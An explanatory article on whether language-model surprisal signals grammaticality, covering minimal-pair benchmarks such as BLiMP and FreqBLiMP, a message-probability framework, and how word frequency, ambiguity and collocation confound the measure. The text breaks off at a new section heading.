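# Surprisal as a Signal of Grammaticality: How Word Frequency, Ambiguity, Idioms and Collocation Confound It

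## Surprisal, grammaticality and the inference from one to the other

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context, relative to a model that assigns probabilities to words. A language model does this by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Language models learn these probabilities from very large collections of text, most of it presumably grammatical, so one would expect ungrammatical sentences to receive low probabilities. For about a decade, researchers have relied on that expectation to test how much grammar the models have learned. However, a sentence can be improbable for many reasons, most of them unrelated to grammar.

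### Surprisal and string probability

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability given everything that precedes it. If the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit:

S(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A token that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0 bits. A token with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

String probability is the probability of a whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Most studies report the log probability, which is the same sum with the opposite sign. The table shows the calculation for "The cats annoy Tim," using invented round probabilities to keep the arithmetic easy.

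| Token | Probability in context | Surprisal (bits) | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 4 |
| cats | 1/2,048 | 11 | 15 |
| annoy | 1/4,096 | 12 | 27 |
| Tim | 1/1,024 | 10 | 37 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 | 39 |

The sentence has a total surprisal of 39 bits, a probability of about one in 550 billion, which is normal for an ordinary sentence. No token can have negative surprisal, so the total can only grow as a sentence gets longer, and a long, dull, correct sentence can easily have a higher total than a short, garbled one.

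Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict reading effort, which differs from grammaticality because plenty of grammatical text is hard to read. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace the idea to work by John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008, who proposed that readers spend more effort on a word the less probable it is in its context. Researchers have tested this proposal mainly against reading times.

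Surprisal also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. *False perspectives on human language* (2023) gives the example of a model that looks only at the preceding word. It cannot distinguish "read the" from "fed the", so it assigns "magazine" the same surprisal after both, while a model with a longer context can tell them apart. Differences between modern neural models are less visible. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small language models of similar size, on sentence endings that people had supplied. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92 but developed quite differently across their internal layers. The researchers advise against treating surprisal values from different models as interchangeable.

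### Grammaticality, acceptability and plausibility

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language, regardless of what it means or how likely anyone is to say it. The standard illustration comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) and *Syntactic Structures* (1957). "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, even though it is nonsense and quite possibly no two of its neighbouring words had occurred together before Chomsky wrote it. Its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", is equally unfamiliar but ungrammatical. Chomsky pointed out that English speakers read the first aloud with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list of unrelated words.

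Chomsky was criticizing the statistical models of his day, which estimated the next word from counts of short word sequences. As the sequences get longer, he argued, such a model excludes more and more grammatical sentences merely because nobody has yet produced them, and it still accepts vast numbers of ungrammatical ones. He concluded that statistical approximation was irrelevant to grammar. His example has held up less well than his argument. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found that it made the reversed string about 200,000 times less probable than the original, a gap of nearly 18 bits. So a statistical model can separate this pair, but that doesn't show it can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings in general.

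Acceptability is how natural a sentence seems to speakers. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky warned against confusing it with grammaticality and gave examples of sentences that are grammatical but nearly unusable. One begins with the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The students recognized a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and every clause follows the ordinary rule for relative clauses. Readers still struggle because one clause sits inside another inside a third, which overloads their memory. For Chomsky, acceptability belongs to the use of language and grammaticality to the knowledge behind it, and he doubted that anyone would find a test that settles grammaticality directly. When researchers ask people about a sentence in an experiment, people report its acceptability, and linguists infer its grammaticality.

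Plausibility is how well a sentence's meaning fits the world. "The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatical but describes something that cannot happen, while "The cats annoys Tim" is ungrammatical but has a clear and plausible meaning.

### Minimal pairs and how a model is scored on them

A language model assigns a nonzero probability to every string, but it does not label strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, considered requiring that ungrammatical sentences have zero probability, but adopted the weaker criterion that when two closely matched sentences differ only in grammaticality, the grammatical one should be more probable. Two such sentences are called a minimal pair, for example "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The word at which the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong, here "annoys", is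 the critical region.

The researcher computes the log probability of each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher value. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing would yield 50%. If "annoys" has a probability of 1/131,072 after "The cats" (17 bits, compared with 12 for "annoy") and nothing else changes, the ungrammatical sentence totals 44 bits and the grammatical one 39. The pair counts as correct, and the 5-bit margin means that the grammatical sentence is 32 times as probable.

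Some researchers score only the critical region. They may compare two verbs after the same beginning ("eats" and "eat" after "The cat") or the same verb after two beginnings ("eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats"). A whole-sentence score also includes the words after the error. If "are numerous" is a far more common phrase than "is numerous", a model could assign a higher probability to "The cats are numerous" than to "The cats is numerous" without assigning a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The cats". However, whole sentences are sometimes the only option. Words such as "any" and "ever" generally need a negative or similar expression earlier in the sentence, so an opening word may turn out to be wrong only several words later.

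The best-known collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It covers 67 types of contrast, called paradigms, grouped under 12 grammatical phenomena, including agreement between determiner and noun ("Rachelle had bought that chair" against "that chairs") and the use of words like "ever" ("The truck has clearly tipped over" against "has ever tipped over"). The team wrote templates for each paradigm, and a program filled them with words to produce 1,000 pairs per paradigm, or 67,000 in all. The program draws on a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, labelled with the grammatical and semantic features that the templates need. The two sentences of a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. To check the grammaticality labels, the team asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in each of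 five pairs per paradigm, which gave 6,700 judgments. The majority choice matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. The templates produce some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair share the oddity, so it should largely cancel out.

Current models still fall short of a perfect score on material of this kind. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated all 67 paradigms with new vocabulary, both common and rare, and seven open models with roughly 4 to 72 billion parameters chose correctly in about 74% to 79% of pairs. Benchmarks of this type also have weaknesses, and not every wrong choice is a failure of grammar.

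### From surprise to ungrammaticality

Grammatical errors tend to raise surprisal, and this research tempts people to reason in the other direction, inferring from a string's high surprisal that the model treats it as ungrammatical. That inference is reliable only if little else raises surprisal, but many other things do. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) lists word frequency, ambiguity, idiom, collocation (words that habitually occur together) and whether the sentence makes sense in its setting.

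Leivada and colleagues compare surprisal to a diner's grimace. Diners grimace when a dish has too much salt, and if the cook varies only the salt, an observer might conclude that a grimace always means too much salt. But diners would also grimace at too much oregano. Leivada and colleagues liken the cook who varies only the salt to an experiment that contains only grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts. Such an experiment has removed every other source of surprise in advance, so its success is weak evidence of what high surprisal means elsewhere.

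The size of the problem depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 1 sentence in 100 contains a grammatical error, and that 90% of the faulty sentences but only 10% of the sound ones exceed some level of surprisal. Among 10,000 sentences, 90 faulty ones and 990 sound ones will exceed that level, so only one in twelve of the surprising sentences is ungrammatical. These figures are invented too, and the result could be much better with a different mix of sentences. But in ordinary edited text, sound sentences greatly outnumber faulty ones, so most surprising sentences will tend to be grammatical.

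Low surprisal doesn't guarantee grammaticality either. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". Only the first is fully grammatical, but a well-calibrated model might give the second a higher probability because people write about men far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. Hu and colleagues attribute this to message probability, which is how likely someone is to want to express a given meaning. Ranking the two sentences this way does not necessarily mean that the model is insensitive to the error.

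### Thresholds, rankings and matched differences

How much harm this does depends on how one uses the surprisals. For example, we can add two sentences about ocelots to the two about cats, giving "ocelots" a surprisal of 19 bits after "The", compared with 11 for "cats", and keeping the other surprisals the same.

| Sentence | Grammatical? | Total surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim. | Yes | 39 |
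| The cats annoys Tim. | No | 44 |
| The ocelots annoy Tim. | Yes | 47 |
| The ocelots annoys Tim. | No | 52 |

The most ambitious use of surprisal is to set an absolute threshold and call every sentence above it ungrammatical. That fails here, because any threshold that accepts the correct ocelots sentence, at 47 bits, also accepts the incorrect cats sentence, at 44. Hu and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on the choice of words. The probabilities of all complete strings sum to at most 1, so at most 2⁴⁴ strings, about 17.6 trillion, can have a surprisal of 44 bits or less. If there is no longest grammatical sentence, there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, and all but finitely many must have a higher surprisal than "The cats annoys Tim". The threshold could rise with sentence length, but then it would no longer depend on string probability alone.

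Ranking unrelated sentences requires no fixed cut-off, only that grammatical sentences mostly be less surprising than ungrammatical ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence ranks above a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect. In the table, three of the four such comparisons come out right, for an AUC of 0.75. Chomsky predicted in 1956 that if strings of equal length were ranked by statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English datasets and scored them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with scores that correct for length or word frequency, which is better than chance but far too low for judging individual sentences.

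A matched difference compares cats only with cats and ocelots only with ocelots, and it ranks both pairs in the table correctly. The rarity of "ocelots" adds 8 bits to the surprisal of both sentences in its pair, so it cancels in the subtraction. White and Arase make the same point about real models, where a rare word can lower the probability of both sentences in a pair while leaving the preference for the grammatical one intact. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same two models that ranked pooled sentences so poorly got about 80% of minimal pairs right.

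People disagree about what to conclude from this contrast. In earlier work quoted by Hu and colleagues, Leivada, Fritz Günther and Vittoria Dentella argued that if probability gave access to grammatical knowledge, there should be a threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They also argued that needing a matched partner already sets models apart from humans, who can judge a sentence by itself. Hu and colleagues reply that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap in a model that has learned how often people say things, because unrelated sentences carry messages of very different probability. The reply seems right as far as it goes. The missing threshold shows that string probability differs from grammaticality, which nobody in the dispute denies, but it leaves open whether grammatical knowledge helped to produce the probabilities. The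 critics also have a point about matched comparisons, because someone must already have decided which two sentences to compare and which of them is correct, so the comparison cannot by itself classify a single sentence.

*LM-Critic* (2021), a system for correcting grammatical errors, tries to get around this problem. The paper reports that a threshold on absolute probability worked poorly. The system instead generates variants close to a sentence in form and meaning, and accepts the sentence only if it is the most probable of the group. By that rule "The ocelots annoy Tim" passes with a surprisal of 47 bits, because "The ocelots annoys Tim" has 52, while "The cats annoys Tim" fails at 44 because one of its variants is more probable. If the correct version of a faulty sentence is not among the variants, the system can accept the faulty one.

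## How meaning and grammar together set a sentence's probability

In the table of cats and ocelots, the rarity of "ocelots" cancelled exactly, because the figures were invented to make it cancel. Hu and colleagues argue that roughly the same should happen with real sentences, and they derive this from a simple account of how people produce text. A writer has a message to express and usually follows the rules of the language, but sometimes makes a mistake. A language model learns from the resulting text, so its probabilities should reflect both how often people want to express each message and how often they make mistakes.

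### Messages, slips and strings

Hu and colleagues write the probability of a string s as a sum over every message m and both values of g, where g is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

P(m) is the probability of the message m, P(g | m) is the chance that a writer with that message gets the grammar right or wrong, and P(s | m, g) is the chance that the result is the string s. The sum is needed because one string can arise in several ways. "The cats annoy Tim" is normally a correct way to express a thought about several cats, but a careless writer who meant one cat could also produce it by adding an "s" to "cat" and dropping the "s" from "annoys".

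In this framework, each message has exactly one grammatical string, which the writer always produces unless they make an error, and each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. A string is grammatical if it correctly expresses some message and ungrammatical otherwise. The framework therefore starts from a given grammar and derives the probabilities that should follow from it.

Errors need a little more machinery. Hu and colleagues assume that a slip has a small probability ε, that each further slip has the same probability, and that K different slips are possible at each step. If the writer has made an error, the chance of ending up with one particular string that lies d slips from the correct one is approximately

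P(s | m, g = 0) ≈ ((1 − ε) / K) · (ε / K)^(d − 1)

Multiplying this by ε, the chance of making an error at all, gives about (ε/K)^d. If ε is 1/100 and K is 10 (invented values), each error makes a string about 1,000 times less probable, which adds about 10 bits of surprisal.

### Why message probability cancels

A grammatical string s gets most of its probability from writers who meant it. They contribute (1 − ε) · P(m), where m is the message that s expresses. Writers who meant something else and slipped contribute a little more, which the derivation treats as negligible. Since 1 − ε is close to 1, this leaves

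log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical string s′ gets all its probability from slips. Each extra slip multiplies the probability by ε/K, so Hu and colleagues keep only the messages whose correct expression is a single slip away. If P(M₁) is the total probability of those messages, then P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) · P(M₁). They express this total relative to the message of the grammatical partner by defining A = P(M₁) / (K · P(m)), which gives

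log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Subtracting the second result from the first removes log P(m), so the grammatical sentence's log probability is higher by −log ε − log A. If A is the same for every pair, this difference doesn't depend on the message. The invented cat and ocelot pairs have this structure. The message contributes 39 bits of surprisal in one pair and 47 in the other, and the agreement error adds 5 bits in both.

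### Wording as part of the message

"Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, so the assumption of one grammatical string per message is false if "message" has its everyday sense. Hu and colleagues therefore define a message as a meaning together with the writer's choices in wording it, which makes the two sentences different messages. Similarly, if a string has two meanings, a single message covers both, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

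Under this definition, a message's probability depends on the sentence's wording as well as on what it describes. Two sentences that differ only in a synonym have different messages, and the one with the rarer word will usually have the less probable message. "Salt and pepper" and "pepper and salt" name the same things, but the first order is conventional and so belongs to a much more probable message. Word frequency, collocation and idiom therefore all raise or lower P(m), as do how plausible the sentence is and how much people care about its subject.

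In lecture slides by the linguist Futrell (2026), GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a surprisal of about 49 bits, compared with about 55 for the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is therefore about 64 times as probable. Snails are not crustaceans, but the two sentences are close enough in meaning to show that rare wording can raise surprisal more than ungrammatical word order does.

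The wide definition also makes log P(s) ≈ log P(m) less informative than it looks. If every grammatical string has its own message, the probability of the message is little more than the probability that someone intends that exact string. The more substantial claim is that the probability of the ungrammatical sentence in a pair should follow that of its correct neighbours. In experiments, the two sentences must therefore share their wording as well as their general sense. If a researcher introduces an error and also swaps a word for a synonym, the message changes, and subtracting one log probability from the other no longer cancels the message's contribution.

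### When the message outweighs the error

Hu and colleagues use a miniature language of eight strings, which combine "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. People on Earth usually talk about one moon, so the message of "The moons emerge" should be the least probable of the three. GPT-2 gave the grammatical strings lower surprisal on average than the ungrammatical ones. However, it also tended to give lower surprisal to strings with "moon" than to strings with "moons", and it gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

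The equations show how an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. "The moon emerge" is one slip from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", so both messages contribute to its probability. If a slip lowers the probability by a factor of 1,000, "The moon emerge" becomes more probable than "The moons emerge" once people are about 1,000 times as likely to write about the one moon as about several.

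Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which differ by a single letter, among the seven minimal pairs in their miniature language. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which requires the ungrammatical string to be almost certainly a failed attempt at its partner's message. "The moon emerge" could be a failed attempt at either "The moons emerge" or "The moon emerges", and it can't almost certainly be both. If most people who write it mean the one moon, its proper partner is "The moon emerges", and comparing it with "The moons emerge" mainly measures how rarely people mention several moons.

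The Cordelia sentences from the previous section have the same structure. "He went to the store herself" could be a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", and both are far more common messages than anything about Cordelia. If those two messages together were 100,000 times as probable as Cordelia's and the slip had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the ungrammatical sentence would be 100 times as probable as "Cordelia went to the store herself". A fair test would compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "Cordelia went to the store himself", so that both sentences contain the name.

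Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox (2025) give a more extreme example, adapted from work on agreement errors by the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller. Their ungrammatical sentence is "The key to the cabinets are on the table", where the verb should agree with "key". Their grammatical sentence begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to say that the key would not go into the keyhole. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people are almost certainly more likely to use the ungrammatical sentence, because its error is common and the grammatical sentence has a complex and unusual meaning.

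Wang and colleagues credit Levy, Kim and Fox with the finding that GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence 146 trillion times more probability, which would undercut the argument. The direction is almost certainly reversed. Both sentences begin with the same five words, so the ratio, about 47 bits, depends entirely on how they continue. For the grammatical sentence to be more probable by that much, the four words "are on the table" would need a surprisal 47 bits higher than that of thirteen words about a rusted key. If the direction is reversed, the thirteen words have 47 bits more surprisal than the four, which is quite ordinary. GPT-2 would then make the ungrammatical sentence 146 trillion times as probable, mostly because the other sentence is longer and more detailed.

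Another pair of sentences about keys and cabinets is much closer in probability. According to Futrell's slides, GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times as probable as the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are rusty", a difference of less than 2 bits. This may be partly because people write about one key more often than about several, as with the moons. It may also be partly because English speakers often make the verb agree with a nearby plural noun, so a language model trained on their text should not give "are" a very low probability after "cabinets".

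### Where the other assumptions fail

The derivation depends on five further assumptions, all about errors. Hu and colleagues consider them generally plausible and add that the exceptions might help researchers understand language models.

One assumption is that people express most of their messages grammatically, so ε is small. This is reasonable for edited text, but it could fail for essays by beginners in a foreign language.

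Another assumption is that the error rate does not vary dramatically from message to message. The cabinets example is a possible exception, and Hu and colleagues mention a second, sentences with three clauses nested inside one another, which writers may often get wrong. Formally, they require only that the covariance between the logarithm of the error rate and log P(m) be smaller than the variance of log P(m). This is enough to make the log probabilities of paired sentences rise and fall together, but the gap between them can still vary. Because the gap includes −log ε, it narrows wherever people make an error often. A small gap can therefore mean that a language model has accurately learned how common a mistake is, and researchers who compare gaps across constructions could misread it as weak knowledge of the rule.

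The derivation also assumes that a grammatical string is not close to much more probable sentences that could turn into it by accident. "I sued the bathroom" breaks this assumption because it is grammatical but hardly anyone means it, and a simple typing error turns "I used the bathroom" into it. If the ordinary sentence is a million times as probable a message and people make this error once in 1,000 attempts, then typing errors produce "I sued the bathroom" about 1,000 times as often as people who mean it. Its probability then depends mainly on how often people write "I used the bathroom", and log P(s) is nowhere near log P(m).

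The derivation also assumes that distant messages are not enormously more probable than near ones, which lets it ignore strings more than one slip away. "A moons emerge" is a possible exception in the miniature language, because it is one slip from "The moons emerge" and two from "A moon emerges". If each slip divides the probability by 1,000, the two-slip route contributes more to the string's probability once the message about a single moon is over 1,000 times as probable as the one about several.

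The last assumption is that A stays about the same from pair to pair. This matters most for subject-verb agreement, because agreement errors usually have two obvious corrections. "The cats annoys Tim" could be a slip for "The cats annoy Tim" or for "The cat annoys Tim". If people write about one cat and several cats equally often, A doubles and the gap shrinks by one bit, which does little harm. For moons, the singular correction can be so much more probable than the plural one that it reverses the ranking. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing nouns whose singular and plural are about equally common in the sentence.

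### Tests on English and Chinese pairs

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the framework and tested the first two on about 280,000 sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and for Chinese they used a version of GPT-2 trained on Chinese text and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-3-8B.

The first prediction is that, across minimal pairs, the log probability of the grammatical sentence correlates with that of its ungrammatical partner, because both contain log P(m). If string probability depended on grammaticality alone, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same near-zero probability, and the correlation would disappear. The correlation should also be weaker for pairs whose sentences differ more in meaning.

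This test used about 277,000 of the pairs. About 202,000 were English, from BLiMP and two other collections, one of which includes 67,000 deliberately implausible pairs. The other 75,000 came from two Chinese benchmarks. To measure how closely the sentences in a pair matched in meaning, the researchers used a separate model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by the distance between the two sentences' embeddings and calculated the correlation in each group.

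The results largely confirmed the prediction in both languages. Log probabilities correlated strongly within pairs, and the correlation generally fell as the distance between the sentences' embeddings grew. The strong correlation is limited evidence for the framework, because the two sentences of a pair usually share most of their words and have about the same length, so a crude statistical model that doesn't model grammar would probably produce a similar correlation. The weakening is somewhat better evidence, although sentences with more distant embeddings are also likely to share fewer words. The distance is also an approximation. In theory, the researchers should have compared the grammatical sentence with the nearest correct version of its partner, but they had no systematic way to find that version for so many sentences, so they used the ungrammatical sentence itself.

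The second prediction concerns human acceptability ratings. Hu and colleagues assume that a sentence's acceptability is a weighted sum of log P(m) and the cost of its errors. If two sentences have the same message, the difference between their ratings depends only on the cost of their errors, as does the difference between their log probabilities. Pairs with a large gap in log probability should therefore also have a large gap in acceptability, and this relation too should weaken as the meanings diverge.

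A true minimal pair contains exactly one error, so if every error had the same effect on probability, every pair would have the same gap and the gaps could not correlate with people's ratings. The second prediction is therefore testable only if the error rate differs between constructions and people's ratings follow those differences. This variation in error rate complicated the derivation of the first prediction.

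This test used a much smaller dataset of 1,883 English pairs and 213 Chinese pairs. The English pairs came from two earlier studies that had randomly sampled examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese pairs came from a textbook on Chinese syntax. In the original experiments, native speakers had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues standardized each participant's ratings to allow for differences in how people use the scale, averaged the ratings for each sentence, and subtracted one average from the other within each pair.

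Some published pairs did not fit the framework's definition of a pair. One matched a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with the ungrammatical "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Someone trying to write the first sentence would not produce the second by mistake, and such mismatches could make the ungrammatical sentences systematically more or less probable as messages. To remove such cases, the researchers dropped the quarter of pairs that differed most in their written form.

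The differences in rating correlated with the differences in log probability in both languages. In English, the correlation also generally fell as the meanings diverged, as predicted. In Chinese, Hu and colleagues found no clear evidence of that decline. They suggest that the English pairs vary more in the range of distances where the drop is clearest, that Chinese speakers' judgments may reflect slightly different factors, or that the model producing the Chinese embeddings may be of lower quality. The last explanation fits a little awkwardly with the first test, which used the same embedding model and did find the expected weakening in Chinese. The small sample may be enough to explain the result. Even before the filtering, 213 pairs divided into ten groups would leave about 21 in each, and correlations based on so few pairs are very noisy. The missing decline in Chinese is weak evidence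 against the framework, but the prediction that the relation weakens with distance has support from only one language.

### The prediction for unpaired sentences

The third prediction is that string probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly when nobody has paired them. Take a grammatical string with message m₁ and an unrelated ungrammatical string whose most likely message is m₂. According to the framework, the grammatical string is more probable only if

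log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > log ε − log K

The right-hand side is negative, so the grammatical string has an advantage equal to the penalty for one slip, which is 10 bits with the invented values above. This advantage separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings well if messages have similar probabilities, but poorly if those probabilities vary widely. For example, if log message probabilities followed the same normal distribution for both kinds of string, the AUC would be about 0.92 with a standard deviation of 5 bits and about 0.64 with one of 20 bits. A standard deviation of 20 bits is easy to reach when sentences differ in length and topic.

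The AUC should stay above 0.5 as long as the grammatical and ungrammatical strings draw their messages from the same distribution, as they do when a researcher pools the members of minimal pairs. In unrelated collections the distributions may differ, and if the ungrammatical strings have more probable messages, the AUC can fall below 0.5. Leivada and colleagues see this appeal to message probability as softening the claimed link between probability and grammaticality. The framework also implies that a score that removes some of the variation in message probability should usually separate the two kinds of string better, and Hu and colleagues tested five scores on that basis.

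## Word frequency and tokenisation

Word frequency is the easiest factor to measure among those that make one message more probable than another, because researchers can count how often a word occurs in a large corpus.

### Separating frequency from context

The surprisal of a word w in a context c has one part that depends only on the word and another that depends on how well the word fits the context. To separate them, multiply and divide the word's probability in context by its overall probability P(w), which is its unigram frequency as a share of all words:

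P(w | c) = P(w) · [P(w | c) / P(w)]

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

surprisal(w in c) = −log P(w) − PMI(w; c)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio in square brackets. It measures how much more probable the word is in this context than overall.

A word that occurs once per million words has a frequency term of about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). If the context makes the word 1,000 times as probable as usual, PMI is about 10 bits and surprisal falls to about 10 bits. For surprisal to fall to 1 bit, the context would have to make the word 500,000 times as probable as usual. A word that makes up 1% of all text has a frequency term of only 6.6 bits, so its surprisal falls to 1 bit when the context makes it 50 times as probable. When a context makes a word less probable than usual, PMI is negative and surprisal exceeds the frequency term.

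P(w) is the same in every context, so the grammar of a sentence can affect a word's surprisal only through PMI. The frequency term cancels when a researcher compares the same word in two contexts, such as "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats", but not when the researcher compares two words in the same context, such as "eats" and "eat" after "The cat". If "eat" is four times as common as "eats", the frequency term lowers its surprisal by 2 bits relative to "eats". The ungrammatical "eat" then has higher surprisal only if its PMI with the context is more than 2 bits below that of "eats".

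Summing the identity over a sentence gives total surprisal as the sum of the frequency terms minus the sum of the PMI terms. Collocation affects surprisal through the PMI terms, while scores such as the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) are designed to remove the frequency terms.

Psycholinguists usually express word frequency on the Zipf scale, which Walter van Heuven and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words has a value of 3, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in frequency. Each additional point also lowers the frequency term by about 3.3 bits, so the term is roughly 3.3 × (9 − Zipf).

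### Minimal pairs with rare words

White and Arase built *FreqBLiMP* to test whether a model still prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair when the words are rare. They generated 1,000 pairs per BLiMP paradigm in each of three frequency bands, called Head, Tail and XTail ("extreme tail"). They controlled the frequency of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but not of names or function words such as "the". Frequencies apply to exact word forms, so "walked" and "walking" count separately.

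| Band | Zipf range | Frequency term (bits) | Grammatical example | Ungrammatical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.5–5.5 | 12–18 | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene. | Andrea isn't responded by Irene. |
| Tail | 2.4–3.2 | 19–22 | All fitters are lauded by most laymen. | All fitters are toiled by most laymen. |
| XTail | 1.2–2.2 | 23–26 | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman. | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman. |

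The rarest words in XTail occur about once in 63 million words. The original BLiMP has a median Zipf value of 4.26, so it mostly tests common vocabulary.

In all seven models, the probability of grammatical sentences fell steadily as their words became rarer. From the most frequent group of sentences (Head) to the least frequent (XTail), the log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, and by between 2.20 and 2.89 in individual models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the software, the average fall is about 3.7 bits per word, or nearly 30 bits for an eight-word sentence. The identity predicts a difference of about this size. The median content word in XTail is 2.2 Zipf points rarer than in Head, which adds about 7 bits of surprisal per content word. Each sentence contains a little over three content words, so frequency alone should add about 24 bits between the typical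 Head sentence and the typical XTail one.

The preference for the grammatical sentence hardly changed. The average difference in log probability between the two sentences of a pair fell from 2.70 in Head to 2.62 in XTail, and accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

| Model | Head (%) | Tail (%) | XTail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
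| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 |

This is good evidence for the cancellation that Hu and colleagues derived. The larger Gemma and Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, while the larger Llama lost less, so larger models were not consistently more robust.

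Accuracy changed much more in some individual paradigms than the averages suggest. On the type of passive shown in the table above, it fell from 80% in Head to 66% in XTail. Only verbs that take an object can normally form a passive, so the model must have learned that "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not. Accuracy also fell, from 97% to 90%, on pairs where a word like "himself" must match the gender of a noun. One such pair contrasts "Every opa isn't slicing himself" with the same sentence ending in "itself", and getting it right depends on knowing that an opa is a grandfather. These rules are the same for common and rare words, but applying them requires a fact about a particular verb or noun, which a model has fewer chances to learn if the word is rare.

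Number agreement held up much better. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2% on determiner-noun agreement and from 83.4% to 85.8% on subject-verb agreement. A plural "-s" is visible even on an unfamiliar noun. White and Arase suggest that common words can also mislead a model where rare words would not. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb should agree with "lieutenant", but "sergeants have" is a natural sequence. The XTail version replaces "sergeants" with "zombis", and "zombis have" is much less familiar, so it favours the wrong verb less strongly.

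The frequency term does not cancel in two paradigms that compare adjectives like "tedious" with predicates like "supposed". "All girls are tedious to treasure" is grammatical, but replacing "tedious" with "supposed" makes it ungrammatical because "treasure" then lacks an object. From Head to XTail, accuracy fell from 47% to 22% in the paradigm where the "tedious" type is correct, and rose from 78% to 90% in the one where the "supposed" type is correct. English has few rare predicates of the "supposed" type, so the generator often had to use words from outside the intended band. In the Tail band, all of the "tedious" words were within the intended range, but only about 11% of the "supposed" words were. The "supposed" words were presumably more common, which would have favoured whichever sentence contained them. White and Arase therefore advise caution about these paradigms.

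Some of the other losses may reflect problems with the test items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. In paradigms where the models had declined, the speakers answered "cannot decide" for 16% of Head pairs and 33% of XTail pairs, often because they didn't know the words. When they decided, they chose the intended sentence 98% of the time in Head and 88% in XTail. Where the models were stable, the speakers stayed near 98% throughout. People also struggle when a judgment depends on the properties of an unfamiliar word, so a model's failure on such a pair is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the grammatical rule.

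### Words that a model has seen only a few times

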